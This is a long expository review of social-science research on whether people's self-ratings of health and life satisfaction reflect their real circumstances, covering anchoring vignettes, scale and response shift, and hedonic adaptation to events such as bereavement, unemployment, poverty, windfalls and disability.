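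Richer people tended to have higher standards, and were often less likely to call a vignette free of difficulty. Correcting for this strengthened the link between income and good health in 14 of 18 comparisons (six aspects of health in each of the three countries). Sen would have predicted a change in this direction, but the changes were small. Bago d'Uva and colleagues measured inequality with a concentration index, which is zero if income makes no difference to health and rises as good health becomes more common among the rich. For most countries and aspects of health, the correction changed the index by no more than 0.005. The exceptions were both in China, where the index rose by 0.019 for pain (76%) and by 0.012 for distress and worry (39%).

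For education, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Better educated people in Indonesia and India judged the vignettes slightly more leniently, so correcting for this slightly reduced the health gap between education groups. In China the correction tended to increase the gap. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health* found that it also increased the gap among older Indonesians. The findings on age conflict too. Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that younger people were generally more lenient, while Salomon and colleagues found the opposite.

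Bago d'Uva and colleagues were disappointed that the corrections were small. They had expected the vignettes to produce larger ones, because death rates and malnutrition differ much more between rich and poor in such countries than ratings of health do. They suspected that the method had missed some of the difference in standards.

Standards may also not have been the main problem. The cut-point model assumes that people perceive their own level of health correctly, on average, and differ only in the words they use for it. A woman with undetected hypertension does not fit this assumption. If she would call a stranger's hypertension "bad" in a vignette but calls her own health "good", the model would treat her standards as high and adjust her health rating upward. Vignettes can therefore reveal low standards but not unrecognised illness, which may account for some of what Sen described.

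Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, looked for different standards without using vignettes. They used data on 33,940 Indians aged 60 and over from the national survey of 1995–96 to test whether people with similar hospital stays, chronic illnesses and disabilities rated their general health alike. Women's ratings varied by region, but within regions there was little sign that men and women, or people with more and less education, judged differently. This fits the idea that standards vary more between states than between neighbours. However, the method can't detect when one group sets all its cut-points lower by the same amount, because that group's answers look exactly like those of a healthier group. Distinguishing the two requires something like a vignette.

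### Whether people read the vignettes alike

The vignette method depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a given description to mean the same level of health. Response consistency means that each respondent judges the imaginary person by the standard she applies to herself.

Vignette equivalence can fail in ways researchers would not guess. King and colleagues considered using a person who could run 20 km as an example of good health. Some people they interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa thought only someone odd or mentally ill would want to run that far, so they judged this person less healthy than one who could run only 5 km.

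Researchers often check whether people put the vignettes in the same order. About three-quarters of respondents in Salomon and colleagues' pilot study matched the average order exactly. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life*, a study of 846 residents of Sydney, found that only 1.4% of vignette ratings were in the wrong order. But this is a weak test, because two groups can agree that a man who needs help to stand up is less mobile than a woman who jogs, even if one group pictures both as healthier than the other group does.

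A stricter test compares how far apart people place the vignettes. If everyone reads them alike, the distance between a mild case and a severe one, after allowing for cut-points, should be the same across sexes, ages and countries. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, applied this test to people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. The vignettes on mobility were rated by 9,375 people and those on memory and learning by 8,788. Vignette equivalence did not hold between countries. Within countries, it held in India and at most of the African sites, but not in Tanzania or at most of the Asian sites.

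Hirve and colleagues tested response consistency at the three sites that had physical and mental measurements, in Ghana, South Africa and India. They estimated one set of cut-points from the vignettes and another from people's ratings of themselves, with walking speed and grip strength as proxies for true mobility and tests such as word recall as proxies for true cognition. The two sets did not match across the sites. The samples were small, at 293 and 373 people, and the method assumes that the measurements capture everything relevant. Someone who walks four metres briskly but reports a mobility problem because her knees hurt on the stairs would wrongly appear to have unusually high standards. Even so, Hirve and colleagues concluded that vignettes could not be used to correct comparisons between these countries.

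*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* reached a similar conclusion about some of the most widely used health vignettes, finding that people in different sociocultural groups seemed to read the same vignette as describing fundamentally different levels of health. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* raises the further concern that people who have had a health problem may rate a vignette about it differently from people who have not. A patient knows what an ordinary day with her illness is like, while a healthy reader has to imagine it, so they could disagree about the vignette even if they used the scale in exactly the same way.

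In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested pictures in place of text, partly because written vignettes take respondents a long time. Until efforts like this succeed, a corrected comparison between countries is better treated as a reason to doubt the uncorrected ranking than as the true ranking.

### The same person before and after illness

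A person's standards can also change over time. Suppose B becomes ill, her health falls from 60 to 35, and over the next few years she comes to judge health as A does. Her answer will rise from "fair" to "good", so a panel study would record an improvement even though her health is 25 points lower.

Health researchers call such cases response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research*, defined it as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, caused by a change in her internal standards, her values, or her idea of what quality of life is. Only the change in internal standards is a scale shift. A former runner with lung disease may come to care less about running and more about her grandchildren. If she then rates her life higher, she may be right, because more of what she cares about is going well. Ubel, Peeters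 and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the Language of "Response Shift"*, objected that using one term for both makes it easy to confuse a new way of using the scale with a real change in quality of life.

One common way to measure a change in standards is the then-test. Suppose a patient rates her energy at 6 both before and after treatment. Researchers then ask her to look back and rate the energy she had before treatment. If she now says 4, they infer that her standards have changed and that she has gained 2 points, a gain that didn't appear in her original ratings. But she may be misremembering. Patients who have gone through an unpleasant treatment have a motive to believe it helped, and people who believe they have improved tend to remember having been worse.

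Small changes to a question can show that people adjust their standards. In *What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?*, Ubel, Jankovic and colleagues (2005) found that older Americans rated their health lower when the top of the scale meant perfect health for a 20-year-old than when it meant perfect health for someone their own age. An old person's high rating can therefore mean good health for their age, even if they don't say so.

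Patients' high ratings need not come from the same source. In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) investigated whether patients seem happier than healthy people expect because the two groups use the rating scale differently, and found that this did not account for the gap. If illness loosened people's standards in general, patients should also rate other people's conditions more generously. But in the Indian survey by Jyani and colleagues, adults with ailments valued the same described health states lower than healthy adults did, which suggests that being ill does not make people more lenient about illness. This evidence is indirect, because the respondents were deciding how many years of life they would give up to avoid an imagined condition, not rating their own lives.

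### Life satisfaction scales

Life satisfaction is harder to anchor than eyesight, because people disagree about what makes a life good. Two readers may rate a vignette about a rich, unmarried engineer differently because one finds the life enviable and the other finds it lonely, not because they use the scale differently.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* by adding calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. People in their online sample differed greatly in how they used rating scales, and these differences were related to demographic characteristics, so they could bias comparisons between groups. Adjusting for habits that affect all of a person's answers changed some standard findings about well-being but not others. Such an adjustment can correct for a habit like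 avoiding the ends of the scale, but it would miss a low standard that a person applies only to her own life, which is the kind that worried Sen.

Average life ratings in the United States hardly rose in the second half of the twentieth century, although Americans became much richer. Prati and Senik (2025), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, suggest that people reinterpret the scale as the world around them changes. They estimate the effect by comparing the ratings people gave at the time with their later ratings of the same past. Suppose people rate their lives 6 in one decade and 6 again in the next, but looking back they rate the earlier decade 5. The old 6 and the new 5 then stand for the same quality of life, so people have gained a point that the averages don't show. With this correction, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

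Prati and Senik also apply the idea to Ukrainians, who reported about the same life satisfaction after the Russian invasion as before it. If people at war come to count an uneventful day as a good one, this scale shift can keep their average rating level while their lives get much worse.

The correction depends on people's memories, which Prati and Senik have themselves shown to be biased. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) used British, German and French surveys to compare people's memories of their past life satisfaction with what they had reported at the time. People tended to understate how satisfied they had been and overstate their improvement, though unhappy people tended to exaggerate how much their lives had got worse. The method cannot distinguish understated past satisfaction from a change in what the scale means to people, so if Americans remembered their past in the same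 way, part of the hidden progress would be an error of memory.

### What a different scale cannot explain

The evidence for scale shift is stronger between countries than within them. Chinese and Mexican respondents' standards differed by about one standard deviation, which is enough to reverse a ranking. Within countries, Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that rich and poor people differed by at most about 6% in their probability of calling a vignette free of difficulty. Dismissing poor people's contentment on the ground that they mean less by "good" would require larger differences than these, or evidence that the vignettes missed them.

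Scale shift also cannot explain facts that do not depend on ratings, such as how many people die or have high blood pressure. Nor can it fully explain what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, found that people who gave lower ratings to their job, relationship or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later. If the ratings reflected only how each person uses the scale, they would not predict who leaves.

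Even where standards do differ, removing the difference is not always right. In India and China, women were about 7% and 9% less likely than men to describe a vignette as free of pain. Bago d'Uva and colleagues thought women might really experience more pain, in which case a health measure should reflect it, and "correcting" women's answers would leave out some of their suffering. The same problem arises with contentment. A woman who has never expected to be free of backache may call her health "good" and feel no distress about it. A vignette could show that her back is worse than her answer suggests, but not that she is less content than she says.

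## Whether feelings return to their earlier level after good and bad events

A woman may rate her life 7 while her husband is alive, 6 in the year he dies and 7 again three years later. Her feelings may have recovered, or a scale shift may have raised her rating while her feelings stayed the same. Set-point theory is the boldest account of such recoveries. It holds that each person has a stable level of happiness, fixed largely by inborn temperament, and that good and bad events move people away from it only for a time. The psychologists Brickman and Campbell described the idea in 1971 as a hedonic treadmill, on which people keep walking but stay in place.

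If the theory held without exception, researchers could learn very little about people's circumstances from their life satisfaction. A woman who had gone hungry for ten years would be about as satisfied as if she had always had enough to eat. Sen's worry about habituation would apply to every lasting hardship and every lasting comfort. Later versions are milder. Some allow personality to affect how far a person adapts, and others place the set point above neutral, since most people in most surveys report being fairly happy.

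Psychologists have proposed several reasons why feelings return to their earlier level. One is habituation, in which a response to something constant weakens, much as people stop noticing a steady hum. Habituation is useful because it leaves attention free for new things, which are more likely to need a reaction. Some psychologists argue that emotions depend on how fast circumstances are changing, so a bad but stable condition would eventually cause no distress.

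Another possible cause is a change in what people compare their situation with. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in 1979 that an object can feel hot or cold depending on the temperature the hand has adapted to, and thought the same was true of health, prestige and wealth. Someone whose salary rises from 30,000 to 40,000 is pleased as long as she remembers living on 30,000. Her pleasure fades once 40,000 seems normal or her new colleagues all earn 50,000.

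Feelings may also return to their earlier level because people think about the event less often. A woman who has just lost her job thinks about it when she wakes up, but a year later she may be thinking about breakfast. The loss may still hurt as much whenever she thinks of it. In that case her momentary mood would recover, but her life satisfaction might not, because a question about her life as a whole reminds her of the loss.

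These causes of adaptation probably work better for some conditions than for others. Frederick and Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that people do not adapt to shortages of what they need to survive and reproduce. If they were right, poverty would be one of the hardest conditions to adapt to.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous evidence for the set point is a small study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). It compared 22 people who had won major lottery prizes, 22 people who had not, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Participants rated their current happiness on a scale from 0 to 5, and also rated their past happiness, the happiness they expected in future, and their enjoyment of everyday pleasures such as talking with a friend.

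The winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the controls at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners took significantly less pleasure in everyday things, at 3.33 compared with 3.82 for the controls. The accident victims' present happiness averaged 2.96, clearly lower than the controls', but people were surprised that it was still above the middle of the scale.

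Popular retellings often turned this into the claim that lottery winners and paralysed people end up equally happy. The subtitle of The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* presents it as an open question which of the two makes people happier. In the 1978 data, the winners were more than a point happier than the accident victims on a scale spanning five points.

The result for the winners is weak too. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 22 would be about 0.6 points either way. The study could easily have missed a lasting gain of half a point.

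Nobody had measured these people's happiness before the accident or the win, so the study could not show whether anyone had returned to an earlier level. The accident victims remembered having been very happy, rating their past happiness at 4.41 on average, compared with 3.32 for the controls. That may be nostalgia, but it may also be partly true, because outgoing people are perhaps more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries. If the victims had been happier than average, comparing them with the controls would understate what they had lost.

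### Following the same people

Panel studies avoid this problem by using each person's own earlier ratings as the comparison. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used twenty yearly waves of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has asked the same people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. For unemployment, their equation was

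LSᵢₜ = αᵢ + β′Xᵢₜ + θ₀U0ᵢₜ + θ₁U1ᵢₜ + θ₂U2ᵢₜ + θ₃U3ᵢₜ + θ₄U4ᵢₜ + θ₅U5ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

LSᵢₜ is the life satisfaction of person i in year t. αᵢ is in effect that person's own average, after allowing for everything else in the equation. Xᵢₜ stands for other things that may have changed, such as age, income, health and number of children. U0 equals 1 if the person has been unemployed for up to a year, U1 equals 1 if she has been unemployed for one to two years, and so on up to U5, for five years or more. εᵢₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

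Each θ is the gap between people's satisfaction at that stage of unemployment and their own normal level. All six will be about equally negative if people do not adapt, and the later ones will be close to zero if they adapt fully.

Suppose a woman's usual rating is 7.0. It falls to 6.0 in her first year of unemployment, and five years later, when she is still unemployed, it is 6.7. For her, θ₀ is −1.0 and θ₅ is −0.3. She has recovered 1 − θ₅/θ₀ = 0.7 of the fall, so she has adapted by 70%.

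The term αᵢ prevents the common error of attributing existing differences in happiness to an event. Unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed and happy people are more likely to marry, so a simple comparison of married and unmarried people would attribute to marriage some happiness that people already had before the wedding. The term also removes any fixed habit of rating high or low, but it does not correct for changes in how a person uses the rating scale over time.

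The result also depends on when the baseline period begins. Suppose a woman whose husband has cancer normally rates her life 7.0 but rates it 6.5 in the last year of his life. If the survey covered only the last two years before his death, her baseline would be 6.75, and a return to 6.75 would count as full recovery although she was still a quarter of a point below her normal rating. Clark, Diener and colleagues therefore ran a separate equation for the four years before each event.

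### Marriage, bereavement and unemployment

The table below gives some of their estimates, in points on the 0 to 10 scale. They observed about 1,000 marriages and 1,000 entries into unemployment for each sex, but only 123 men and 377 women who lost a spouse.

| Event | First year | 2 to 3 years on | 5 or more years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
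| Death of spouse, men | −1.02 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Death of spouse, women | −1.02 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15 |

Marriage fits set-point theory well. Among people who stayed married, the gain in satisfaction was gone within two to three years. Men's satisfaction was already 0.32 points higher in the year before the wedding, so people seem to have been happier only in the years around it.

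Bereavement had the largest immediate effect of the six events in the study, and most of it had faded after two years. Women's satisfaction had fallen by about half a point in the year before their husbands died, probably because many of the husbands were ill. Some of the widows' later gain may come from a baseline lowered by such years. The estimates also seem to compare widowhood with never having been married, and married people in these data were about 0.2 points more satisfied than people who had never married. Compared with married life, the immediate fall was therefore nearer 1.2 points, but the long-run figures still amount to a full recovery.

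These figures come from a question about life as a whole, so a widow could grieve for her husband every day and still judge that her life was going well.

Unemployment followed a different course. Men who had been unemployed for four to five years were 0.85 points below their own level when outside the labour force, slightly worse than in their first year of unemployment. After five or more years the gap was smaller, at 0.52, which is about 32% adaptation by the formula above, but that figure rests on 70 observations. It also understates the loss relative to having a job, because employed men were 0.23 points above the same baseline. Compared with when they had a job, men were about one point lower in their first year of unemployment and about three-quarters of a point lower after five or more years.

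Women seemed to recover more, but the last figure in the table is based on only 33 observations. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.4.

These estimates leave out people once they found work, so they describe those who stayed unemployed. Some of them may have had short jobs between interviews, and losing such a job could renew the shock. When Clark, Diener and colleagues counted only unbroken spells of unemployment, they still found no adaptation among men, though women recovered after four years.

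The study also looked at layoffs, whether or not the person later found work. Men's satisfaction was 0.25 points lower in the first year after a layoff and 0.20 points lower in the second, and by the third the effect was gone. People seem to recover from losing a job but not from staying unemployed, perhaps because unemployment keeps producing new setbacks, such as rejected applications, while a layoff is a single event.

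*Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) pooled many studies that had followed people through family and work events. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgments of their lives than on their feelings. A panel study that measures only life satisfaction may therefore overstate the effect of a lasting hardship on people's daily feelings.

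### Windfalls

Lotteries are a better test of whether money has a lasting effect, because chance decides who gets it. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and received responses in 3,362 of the 4,840 cases they selected. Most had won with a scratch card that qualified them for a daily television show, where another draw set the size of the prize. Lump sums ranged from $7,000 to $700,000, and some players instead won a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. In another lottery, the researchers matched each big winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets.

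The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so it did not prompt winners to think about their luck when they answered. The researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any answers, which kept them from searching for a specification that gave a striking result.

Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. If Swedish ratings are spread about as widely as German ones, that is roughly 0.07 points on the 0 to 10 scale, and a prize of $500,000 would add about a third of a point. The effect was small but did not shrink over the years. The researchers attributed it largely to greater satisfaction with personal finances.

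The effects on happiness and on a measure of mental health were smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. The attention account would predict this, since a winner considers her savings when asked to judge her life as a whole but isn't thinking about them on an ordinary afternoon. However, the happiness question was also general ("All things considered, how happy would you say that you are?"), so the study did not measure momentary mood. And since the first answers came five years after a draw, the researchers could not tell whether there had been a larger early effect that had already faded.

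Other research on income has found much more adaptation. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch used the same German survey as Clark, Diener and colleagues, and found in 2010 that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years, though not to changes in the prestige of their occupation. But survey respondents' income may rise because they work longer hours or take a more stressful job, which could offset the benefit of the money. A lottery prize brings only money, so the Swedish result is probably better evidence about money itself.

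### New houses for slum dwellers

Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied people whose basic needs, unlike those of the Swedish lottery winners, were not already met. The charity TECHO builds simple houses for families in the worst informal settlements of Latin America, where many live in homes with dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin and plastic. The new houses measure 18 square metres and have insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. Each costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of that.

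TECHO could not build for everyone, so it chose families by lottery. The study covered 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO offered a house to 57% of the households, and over 85% of those received one. The researchers compared everyone offered a house with everyone not offered one, so that families' ability to afford the payment would not bias the results.

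TECHO also built in two phases, but the follow-up survey in each country took place at one time, when families in the later phase had had their houses for about 16 months on average and families in the earlier phase for about 24. The share of families satisfied with their quality of life was about 20 percentage points higher in the 16-month group than among families who had not been offered a house, and about 8 points higher in the 24-month group. The gain was therefore about 60% smaller in the group that had had its houses eight months longer. People sometimes misread this as a 60% loss within eight months of moving in.

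Satisfaction with the floor, walls and roof, and with protection from rain, showed a similar pattern. It was 54% to 97% higher among families who had spent 16 months in a new house, and these gains were 41% to 55% smaller among families who had spent 24 months. Even after two years, though, families who had been offered houses were more satisfied than families who had not, and the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the gain had disappeared entirely.

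The comparison between the phases is the weak point, because the lottery decided who got a house within each settlement but not which settlements came first. Families in the two phases gave similar answers before the building began, which makes the comparison more credible. Satisfaction declined by a similar amount in all three countries, but the decline was statistically clear only in Mexico, where the sample was largest. In El Salvador, many control families had no recorded answer about quality of life, and the researchers filled in 84 of the gaps as "satisfied" to be cautious. Without those filled-in answers, the gain at 16 months was 26 points and the decline was 16.5, so about the same share of the gain faded.

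The families therefore adapted considerably to an improvement in something they needed, contrary to what Frederick and Loewenstein expected. It does not follow that people adapt equally to losing such things, since someone who loses a dry floor gets wet every time it rains.

### Falling into poverty

The most direct evidence on becoming poor comes from the same German survey. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) used about 438,000 answers from 53,867 people between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household's income, divided by the square root of the number of people in it, was below 60% of the national median for that year. A family of four with 40,000 euros is therefore treated the same as a single person with 20,000. About 12% of the answers came from people who were poor at the time, and their incomes were on average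 24% below the poverty line.

Poverty lowered life satisfaction, and deeper poverty lowered it more. The same people were 0.14 points less satisfied when their income was just below the poverty line than when they were not poor, and 0.35 points less satisfied when it was half the line. The larger drop is about the same size as the one after a marital separation.

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi tested whether the effect faded by following 8,115 people from their first observed entry into poverty, using the same kind of equation as for unemployment.

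| Time since becoming poor | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 1 to 2 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| 2 to 3 years | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 3 to 4 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| 4 to 5 years | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 5 years or more | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

Across the whole sample, the gap after five or more years was only about 8% smaller than in the first year. The long-run figure has a margin of error of about 0.1 points either way, so the data are roughly compatible with anything from recovering half the loss to a moderate further decline. They rule out a full return to the earlier level.

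Women's satisfaction rose after five years in poverty, driven by those who were 60 or older when they became poor. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi suspected a link to widowhood, from which people recover. Fewer than 300 of women's roughly 4,600 spells of poverty lasted five years.

Unemployment does not seem to explain the result, although poverty often follows the loss of a job and people were already known not to adapt to unemployment. Fewer than one in ten entries into poverty coincided with unemployment, and satisfaction recovered more in those cases than in the others, probably because some people found work while their households remained poor. Satisfaction also recovered sharply among people who became poor when they lost a partner, but they made up only 3% of entries. The most common identifiable cause was a change in household size, such as a new child, which accounted for about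 a quarter of entries, and people in this group did not adapt.

The result also changed little when the researchers drew the poverty line differently. A relative line can push someone into poverty while her income is rising, if other people's incomes rise faster, so they tried a line fixed at its 1992 level and adjusted only for prices. They also tried a lower line, at 57% of the median, and separate lines for each German state. Finally, they checked whether people were growing poorer the longer they stayed poor, which could have hidden some adaptation, and this did not change the result either.

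Poverty reduced life satisfaction about twice as much as other falls in income did. People did not seem to adapt to those falls either while their income stayed below its earlier level. Di Tella and his co-authors found full adaptation within four years in the same survey, which is hard to reconcile with this result. But their study averaged over rises and falls of every size, and people may adapt more easily to a rise than to a fall.

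The German result also matters for the question of scale shift. The ratings did not recover, so neither feelings nor standards adjusted enough to restore them. It is still possible that people felt steadily worse while expecting steadily less, but nothing in the study suggests this.

### People the panels miss

Panel studies lose people over time, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose poverty permanently lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points in half of a group and by 0.6 points in the other half. In the first year the average loss is 0.4. If everyone in the harder-hit half then stops answering the survey, the measured average loss falls to 0.2, and the group appears to have adapted by 50% although nobody has adapted.

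The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Resilient people may both recover emotionally and escape poverty sooner, which would leave mostly less resilient people among the long-term poor. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi checked for such effects by comparing the first and later years of poverty among people who were poor for more than four years. The loss was 0.30 points in the first year and 0.28 after five or more years, so short spells dropping out of the sample do not explain the flat pattern. The check cannot show how people who left the survey would have felt later. The 2008 study of marriage, bereavement and unemployment did not correct for people who left.

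Poverty's effect on life satisfaction is harder to measure in people who have always been poor. The German poverty study excluded anyone who was already poor when first surveyed, because the researchers could not tell how long they had been poor or how satisfied they had been before. Including people who stayed poor throughout the survey would not have helped. If someone is poor every year and always rates her life 5, the equation cannot separate her own average from the effect of poverty. Her natural level could be 7, with poverty lowering it by 2 points, or it could be 5, with poverty having no effect.

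Yet these are the people Sen had in mind, and the women near Mahabubnagar had never been better off either. The Germans in the study had recently been better off, typically by over 40% of their income, and knew what they had lost. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi compared people by their fathers' education, as a rough sign of a poor childhood, and found similar results in each group. But a German adult with a poorly educated father is in a very different position from someone in a village without a water supply, and a German household below the poverty line would seldom lack one.

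People who have always been poor have no better earlier period to compare with, but experiments that improve their lives can test whether their satisfaction changes. The slum dwellers' satisfaction rose by about 40% when they got better houses, which would be unlikely if they had been fully content with cardboard walls. According to Lindqvist and colleagues, cash grants also raised reported well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, though not in Ecuador. These gains suggest that many very poor people had not fully adapted to their conditions, but they don't show how dissatisfied people were beforehand. The housing experiment also followed families for only about two years, and most of the gain in their satisfaction with life had disappeared by then.

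## How disabled people rate their lives

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) set out to explain why some people with serious disabilities call their lives good when most outsiders expect those lives to be bad. They interviewed 153 disabled people using semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but let the interviewer follow up on answers. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent.

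Albrecht and Devlieger concluded from the interviews that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people and one's surroundings. This seemed to apply both to people who rated their lives well and to those who rated them badly. If this is right, a disabled person's satisfaction depends on much besides her impairment, and outsiders who picture only the impairment will guess wrong. But the only evidence of balance in the interviews is what people said about it, and someone who is content because she has a cheerful temperament may well describe her life as balanced.

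The study cannot show whether disabled people are as satisfied as anyone else, because it had no comparison group. The 54% of interviewees who called their lives good or excellent would be a large shortfall if 85% of their non-disabled neighbours would have said the same, but almost none if the figure were 55%. The sample was also not random. People who agree to a long interview may have come to terms with their disability more often than people who refuse, or may have more to complain about. Even a random sample of 153 would have had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Some people cite the study as proof that disability does no harm, but nearly half of the interviewees did not call their lives good.

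### Comparisons with non-disabled people

In *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023), the philosopher Hiller concludes that disabled people in wealthy countries are typically satisfied with their lives, but quite a bit less satisfied than other people. He searched two databases, went through the first 1,000 results of each search, and found ten papers published since 2000 that compared the well-being of disabled people in general with that of non-disabled people. He also reviewed research on thirteen particular conditions.

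In a very large sample, Mehnert and colleagues (1990) found that more than two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied with their lives, but that they were over four times as likely as non-disabled people to be dissatisfied. Satisfaction fell with severity, from 86% very or somewhat satisfied among people with slight disabilities to 80% among those with moderate disabilities, 61% among those with somewhat severe ones and 49% among those with very severe ones. Albrecht and Devlieger's 54% falls towards the lower end of this range, but it refers to having a good quality of life, which is not quite the same as being satisfied.

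The largest study in the review covered 21 European countries, and disabled people had lower life satisfaction and emotional well-being in all of them. Even in Finland, where they fared best, their emotional well-being was about half a standard deviation below average.

In his narrative review, Hiller weighed the studies by judgement and did not pool their results into a single estimate. The studies define disability differently, and the European study included people whose illness hampered their daily activities, some of whom may have been ill only briefly. Surveys that question people once also include some who became disabled only recently, and their lower ratings reduce the average.

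### Before and after becoming disabled

*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) used the British Household Panel Survey, in which people rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7 every year. It counted people as disabled only if long-term sickness or disability kept them from working. It classed their disability as moderate if they could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes, and as severe if they could not do one or more of these.

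The survey had at least five consecutive years of ratings for 61 people who became disabled. Their average was about 4.8 in each of the two years before they first reported being disabled, 3.7 in the year they reported it, and 4.1 two years later, so they regained a little over a third of what they had lost. The average for non-disabled people was 5.28, which means this group was already about half a point less satisfied beforehand. Some of them were probably falling ill gradually, and disability is also more common among people who are disadvantaged in other ways. Comparing disabled and non-disabled people at one moment would therefore overstate how much the disability itself lowered disabled people's satisfaction.

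An even smaller group had been disabled by accidents, which are less likely to follow years of declining health. Their satisfaction fell by nearly 2 points, and they regained just over half of that within two years.

For a better estimate, Oswald and Powdthavee used all the people in the survey and fitted this equation:

LSᵢₜ = α₀ + α₁Dᵢₜ + α₂Pᵢₜ + α₃(Dᵢₜ × Pᵢₜ) + γ′Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

LSᵢₜ is again life satisfaction, and Xᵢₜ is other characteristics such as age and income. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the person is disabled that year and 0 if not. Pᵢₜ is the share of the previous three years in which the person was disabled, so it is 0 for someone newly disabled and 1 for someone disabled throughout. Satisfaction changes by α₁ for a newly disabled person and by α₁ + α₂ + α₃ for a disabled person who was also disabled in all three previous years. If the second number is closer to zero than the first, people have adapted.

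Oswald and Powdthavee estimated the equation with two models. The fixed-effects model compares each person only with herself in other years, while the random-effects model also uses differences between people. The results, in points on the 1 to 7 scale, were very different.

| Model and severity | Newly disabled | Disabled for three previous years | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, moderate | −0.41 | −0.20 | 52% |
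| Fixed effects, severe | −0.60 | −0.41 | 32% |
| Random effects, moderate | −0.63 | −0.77 | none |
| Random effects, severe | −0.96 | −1.06 | none |

In a hypothetical survey, Ann is disabled throughout and always rates her life 4. Beth normally rates hers 6, and rates it 5 when she becomes disabled. A researcher who compares the two might wrongly infer that satisfaction drops to 5 at first and then falls to 4 over the years, although neither woman's rating fell while she was disabled. The fixed-effects model avoids this mistake, which the random-effects model can make, so the fixed-effects figures are probably the better guide to adaptation. They are imprecise, though, and the estimated recovery from severe disability doubled to about 64% when Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who had answered in every year.

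The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British survey and the German panel in 2007 and reached a different conclusion. According to Hiller, Lucas found that people with mild disabilities lost very little satisfaction, while people with moderate or severe ones lost a lot and did not regain it over the following years. After Lucas allowed for changes in work and income, their satisfaction was still half a standard deviation below its earlier level. Oswald and Powdthavee suspected that the disagreement came from his statistical method, which is closer to random effects, but said they could not be certain.

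Later studies disagree about whether life satisfaction recovers after the onset of disability. Jones and colleagues (2018) found a steep fall in Australia that did not reverse over the following nine years. *Can time heal all wounds*, a study of chronic diseases and functional limitations, found that life satisfaction returned to its level before the limitations began. Pagán-Rodríguez found nearly the same in the German panel for men who had been disabled for five years. Hiller discounts this result because 63% of the people Pagán-Rodríguez counted as disabled had only reported poor health for two years running, and they stayed in the sample even if they later recovered. Recovering from an illness would naturally raise their satisfaction without any adaptation to disability.

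Part of the disagreement may come from the mix of people in each sample. Poole (2022), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, used nine waves of Understanding Society and found that severity mattered most to how satisfaction changed after onset. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) analysed data on 11,680 people, 307 of whom became disabled within four years. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones. Agreeable people are warm and cooperative, so they may find it easier to keep the relationships that Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees relied on.

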